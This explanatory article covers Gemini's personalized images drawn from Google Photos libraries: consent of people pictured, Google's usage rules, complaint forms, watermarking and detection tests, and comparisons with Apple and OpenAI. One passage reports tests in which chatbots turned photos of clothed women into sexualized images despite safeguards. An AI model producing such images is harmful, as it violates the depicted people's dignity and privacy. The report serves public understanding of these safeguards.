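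A user who disconnects Google Photos only from Gemini may still contribute to training through Search, where Google's rules are much like those for Gemini. Google doesn't train directly on the photos in the library, but it may train on summaries, inferences and generated media, and human reviewers see some of this material.

A broader option is to turn off Personalized Recommendations in Search services. Shah says this setting also covers previous searches, preferences and activity on other sites linked to the account. Search will still use the person's location, age and earlier searches, so results won't be entirely generic.

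Users can also turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center, Google's page for advertising settings. That may be enough for someone who objects only to targeted ads, but TechSpot notes that it doesn't necessarily stop connected apps from supplying data to the AI features. Anyone who doesn't want Search to use their photos has to disconnect the library as well.

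## The other people in the photos

Only the account holder has to agree before Gemini can use a Google Photos library. Google doesn't ask the friends, relatives and children in the pictures. Since labels are private to the account, those people can't check whether the user has labelled them.

### The objection

Photography writers raised this problem soon after the release. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* (2026) points out that the account holder can opt in, but a four-year-old or a friend who happened to be in a birthday party photo can't. Gavilan adds in *Google Gemini’s New Update Blurs Line Between Private Photos and AI Images* that photographers' libraries often contain client work that nobody meant to reuse in synthetic pictures.

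The strongest form of the objection is that people in the photos can't control how their information is used, whether or not the resulting picture is embarrassing. Suppose the mother in Ohio has labelled a friend. Google Photos then holds a face model of the friend, a name and perhaps a relationship. According to Google, the mother can also save facts about a person in her library, such as their gender or birth year. Gemini can use some of this to draw the friend in any scene the mother thinks of. The friend can't see, correct or withdraw the information, because all the controls are in the mother's account. The friend also bears most of the risk if a picture made for the mother's amusement is insulting or reaches the wrong people.

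Children are a harder case, though not always for the reason PhotoWorkout gives. Parents make many decisions about their own children's photos, and most people would accept the mother's agreement on behalf of seven-year-old Ada, though Ada may still object when she is fifteen. But the mother can't agree on behalf of the other children at Ada's birthday party, whose parents agreed at most to have them photographed.

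PhotoWorkout weakens its case in places. It correctly describes the feature as off by default in the United States, but in another passage describes it as on by default. It cites a popular Reddit post by a parent who kept seeing AI pictures of their children appear in Google Photos, whereas Gemini makes a personalized image when the user asks for one. It also treats the feature's absence from Europe as close to an admission by Google, although Google could be just as worried about the law on its users' own data.

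### Three replies

Even before this feature, users could upload a friend's photo to Gemini without asking her, as Ars Technica noted. Uploading may be worse for her in one respect, because Google may then train on the photo itself.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the feature created the consent problem, but a weaker defence of the feature itself, because making something easier usually leads more people to do it. A user who has to find a friend's photo and upload it has a moment to wonder whether the friend would mind.

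iPhone in Canada's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Put Your Face in AI Images* (2026) points out that the labels already existed. But people made them mainly to find pictures. A grandmother who was happy to be labelled "Grandma" in a searchable album hasn't agreed to become a clay figure on a sledge in an AI image. She may well be delighted, but nobody can know that without asking her.

The third reply is that Gemini first shows the picture only to the user, who can delete it. This is probably the best of the three replies for ordinary family pictures, where most of the possible harm comes from sharing. But a reviewer may also see the generated picture, and some pictures would wrong the person in them even if nobody else saw them. Google's rules reflect the second point, since they forbid generating certain images as well as distributing them.

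So users can do roughly what they could already do with other people's likenesses, but the automatic step makes it easier. Gemini now also picks the people when the user writes only "my family", so a cousin who hates having his picture taken can end up in an AI picture without anybody having chosen to include him.

### What Google forbids

Google used to be much more cautious about generating pictures of people. When Gemini resumed generating them in 2024, product director Dave Citron wrote that Google didn't support "photorealistic, identifiable individuals" or "depictions of minors", as MediaPost reported. Personalized images clearly depart from the first limit, since they are meant to show identifiable people.

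The main rules are now in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Users may not generate or distribute:

- content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation
- intimate images of people who haven't consented, or sexually explicit content in general
- content that harasses, bullies or insults others
- impersonations of a living or dead person, without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive
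- content that violates other people's privacy, for example by using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent"

Google also forbids presenting AI-made content as solely human work to deceive people. It may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

The rule on deception depends on what the user does with a picture. The mother isn't trying to deceive anyone if she sends her sister an image of Tom on the summit of Everest as a joke, but Tom breaks the rule if he sends the same image to a sponsor as proof that he climbed it.

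The privacy rule is harder to apply. The term "legally-required" limits it to cases where a law requires consent, as the biometric laws of Texas and Illinois do for face data. But Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, which explains enforcement, gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, without mentioning the law. Read literally, that would cover a clay portrait of a cousin made without the cousin's consent, which is almost exactly the kind of picture Google uses to advertise the feature. Google presumably has more harmful uses in mind. On its help page for image generation, it tells users only not to violate others' "copyright or privacy rights", which leaves unclear whether the portrait is allowed.

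Google enforces the rules with automated systems and human review. It notifies users when it confirms a violation, and may restrict their accounts for repeated violations. Users can appeal. Google may also remove an image when its systems detect a possible violation.

### Children, sexual content and the evidence on safeguards

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* states that Gemini shouldn't produce anything that exploits or sexualizes children. It contains no general ban on drawing a child, so an ordinary picture of Ada on a sledge appears to be allowed, though Google doesn't seem to have said so outright. In *Content policy clarification*, a developer named Julie asked whether a commercial service could turn real children's photos into illustrations with their parents' consent. The answer was that Google doesn't issue documented approvals for individual uses. Her question was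 about Google's developer tools, but parents using the app don't have a clearer rule.

Google checks requests as well as results. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) for requests related to child safety. Google uses some checks to look for known abuse material and others to judge whether a request might break the rules.

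These safeguards sometimes fail. Google admits in its guidelines that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines". In December, The Star (2025) reported that limited tests by WIRED magazine found mainstream chatbots could still turn photos of clothed women into sexualized images. Google replied that it prohibits sexually explicit content and keeps updating its tools.

Those tests came before the Google Photos connection and don't give a failure rate. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026), a later study of how image editors handle unsafe requests, used the original Nano Banana, not the newer models. Google doesn't appear to have published any test of its limits on images made from a connected library. Such a test would be the most relevant evidence, because the library supplies real faces, many of them children's.

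### Complaining about a picture

A person can file a complaint with Google if someone has used Google's AI to generate their likeness without their consent. They have to be at least 18, have a personal Google account and live in a region where Google's selfie verification works. They give their full legal name, upload the picture and take a selfie so that Google can check that they are the person in it. If Google's system classifies the picture as not made by Google AI, they can't submit the complaint.

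After a complaint, Google may restrict the account of the person who made the image. Asking Google to remove the picture takes a separate report, and Google doesn't give updates on the investigation.

This gives the mother's friend some protection after the fact, but only if she has seen the picture and has a copy. To complain, she must also give Google a verified image of her face. Children can't use the form, and Google doesn't mention a way for parents to file it for them, though a parent can still use Google's general form for reporting illegal content.

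### How Google marks the images

An image from Gemini can carry three marks showing that AI made it.

| Mark | Where it is | What it survives | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | A small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner | Copying and screenshots, unless someone crops it out | Look at the picture |
| SynthID | Hidden in the picture itself | Most everyday edits, and usually uploading | Ask Gemini |
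| C2PA record | In data attached to the file | Sending the unchanged file, but not a screenshot or most uploads | Ask Gemini or use a Content Credentials checker |

The visible mark has been optional since August 2026. When Google launched its image checker, it planned to keep the mark on all images from free and AI Pro accounts, according to TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made*. Woodward then announced a "Media watermark" setting that lets users hide it, except where the law requires one. He said Google was balancing "creative control and safety" (TechRadar, 2026). The two invisible marks remain, Thurrott reported. The change matters for the people in the photos because a relative who sees a realistic picture in a family chat is unlikely to upload it to a checker.

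SynthID is a watermark from Google DeepMind. After the image model finishes a picture, a second program changes it slightly, in a way people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of alteration, including colour changes, added noise and lower quality. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. It recognised 99.98% of the marked pictures on average, 99.72% with each alteration at its strongest, and 98.06% with combinations of strong alterations.

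These are excellent results, but the researchers work for Google DeepMind and tested a version made for outside partners, not the one in Gemini. They also write that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible. Independent tests of detectors have had worse results. The publication Indicator tried the detectors that AI companies offered in August 2026 and found that only one recognised all the images from its own company's generator.

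The C2PA record, also called Content Credentials, is a signed history of the file. It can show which company supplied the information and whether AI was involved. If someone tampers with the history, a checker will report an error. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record entirely. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is a real photograph.

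### What a recipient can find out

If the grandparents wonder whether the sledging picture is real, they can sign in to Gemini, upload it and ask "Is this AI-generated?" According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini checks for SynthID and Content Credentials, although the iPhone app didn't yet support Content Credentials. Users get about ten image checks in 24 hours. Google recommends cropping screenshots tightly around the picture and advises against uploading collages.

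A positive SynthID result means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the image. The result is the same for an invented sledging trip as for a photo of a real one from which somebody erased a stranger, so the recipient may still have to ask the sender. A negative result is weaker evidence. Google says it means that Google AI didn't make the picture, but also says that the detector may miss a watermark after many alterations. The picture could also come from another company's model.

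Checking each picture in a new chat is sensible, because Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini mixed up the results for different pictures within one conversation. Google said in July that it had fixed the fault.

Social media platforms can read the hidden marks too. In the best recent test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-made, including all seven from Gemini. The Gemini result is encouraging but thin evidence, because only three of the seven uploads were still images, and all three were copies of one picture with its marks intact.

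Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded some of the posts again. The platforms had mostly stripped the standard records from the files, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still find their own signals. That supports Google's claim that SynthID lasts longer than attached data. A relative who saves the picture from Instagram will therefore probably have to use SynthID to check it.

Labels have apparently become more common during the year. Instagram labelled only 14% of test uploads in an earlier audit by Indicator, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, compared with 14 of 17 (82%) in September. The two tests used different tools and numbers of files, so the real improvement may be smaller.

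### How Apple and OpenAI handled consent

Apple's Image Playground, released in December 2024, is the closest equivalent to Google's feature. It lets iPhone, iPad and Mac users pick a person they have named in their photo library and make a picture of them. As in Gemini, the library's owner doesn't need that person's permission.

Apple reduced the risk in other ways with Image Playground. The user picks the person directly, so the app doesn't have to work out who "my family" is. The original version ran on the device and drew only in styles such as animation and illustration, which don't look like photos. In September 2025, iOS 26 added ChatGPT styles to the app, which sends those requests to OpenAI if the user agrees. Any later move towards realistic pictures would weaken the comparison.

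OpenAI tried a very different approach in September 2025 with Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. To let others use their likeness, people first recorded themselves, which also helped verify their identity. They could then choose who could use it, from only themselves to everyone, and withdraw permission later. They could also see any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts.

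OpenAI's system answers the main objection to Google's design, because the person in the picture gives permission and can withdraw it. It would be awkward for a family portrait, since every grandparent would need an account and a recording, a small child couldn't meaningfully agree, and a dead relative couldn't agree at all. In March 2026, OpenAI also announced that it was closing the Sora app, the main place where the system was used. The video technology was still available in September, when Rijsbosch and colleagues made their OpenAI test video in the company's developer playground.

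Google could adopt part of the idea, for example by asking labelled adults who have Google accounts whether they want to appear in other people's AI images, and letting the user decide about everyone else. Google would then have to link a private label to a real account, which raises another privacy problem.

### Choices for the user

Until something like that exists, users have to ask the other people themselves. A good first step is to label only those who would expect to appear in family pictures, leaving out clients, other people's children and anyone who dislikes being photographed. Removing a label makes it harder for Gemini to find someone by name, but Google doesn't promise that this keeps them out of every picture. PhotoWorkout recommends that parents turn off Face Groups altogether, which is more thorough but also means giving up personalized images of themselves.

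Asking before every picture would be excessive. Few relatives would object to a clay figure that stays in the family. The case for asking is much stronger when:

- the picture is realistic enough to pass for a photo
- it shows someone else's child, in which case the parent should decide
- it shows the person ill, undressed, drunk or doing something they disapprove of
- it includes someone who has died, whose close family may find it painful
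- the user wants to post it publicly or use it for work

A child who is old enough to have an opinion should get a say too, even when the parent could decide alone.

Before sharing, the user should check that everyone in the picture is meant to be there, including people in the background. The user should leave the visible mark on a realistic image and can add a few words such as "made with Gemini", which will be clearer to most relatives than a small sign in the corner. It is better to send the downloaded file than a screenshot, because the file may still carry the C2PA record. If the mother wants to post the sledging picture where strangers can see it, she should show it to Tom first.
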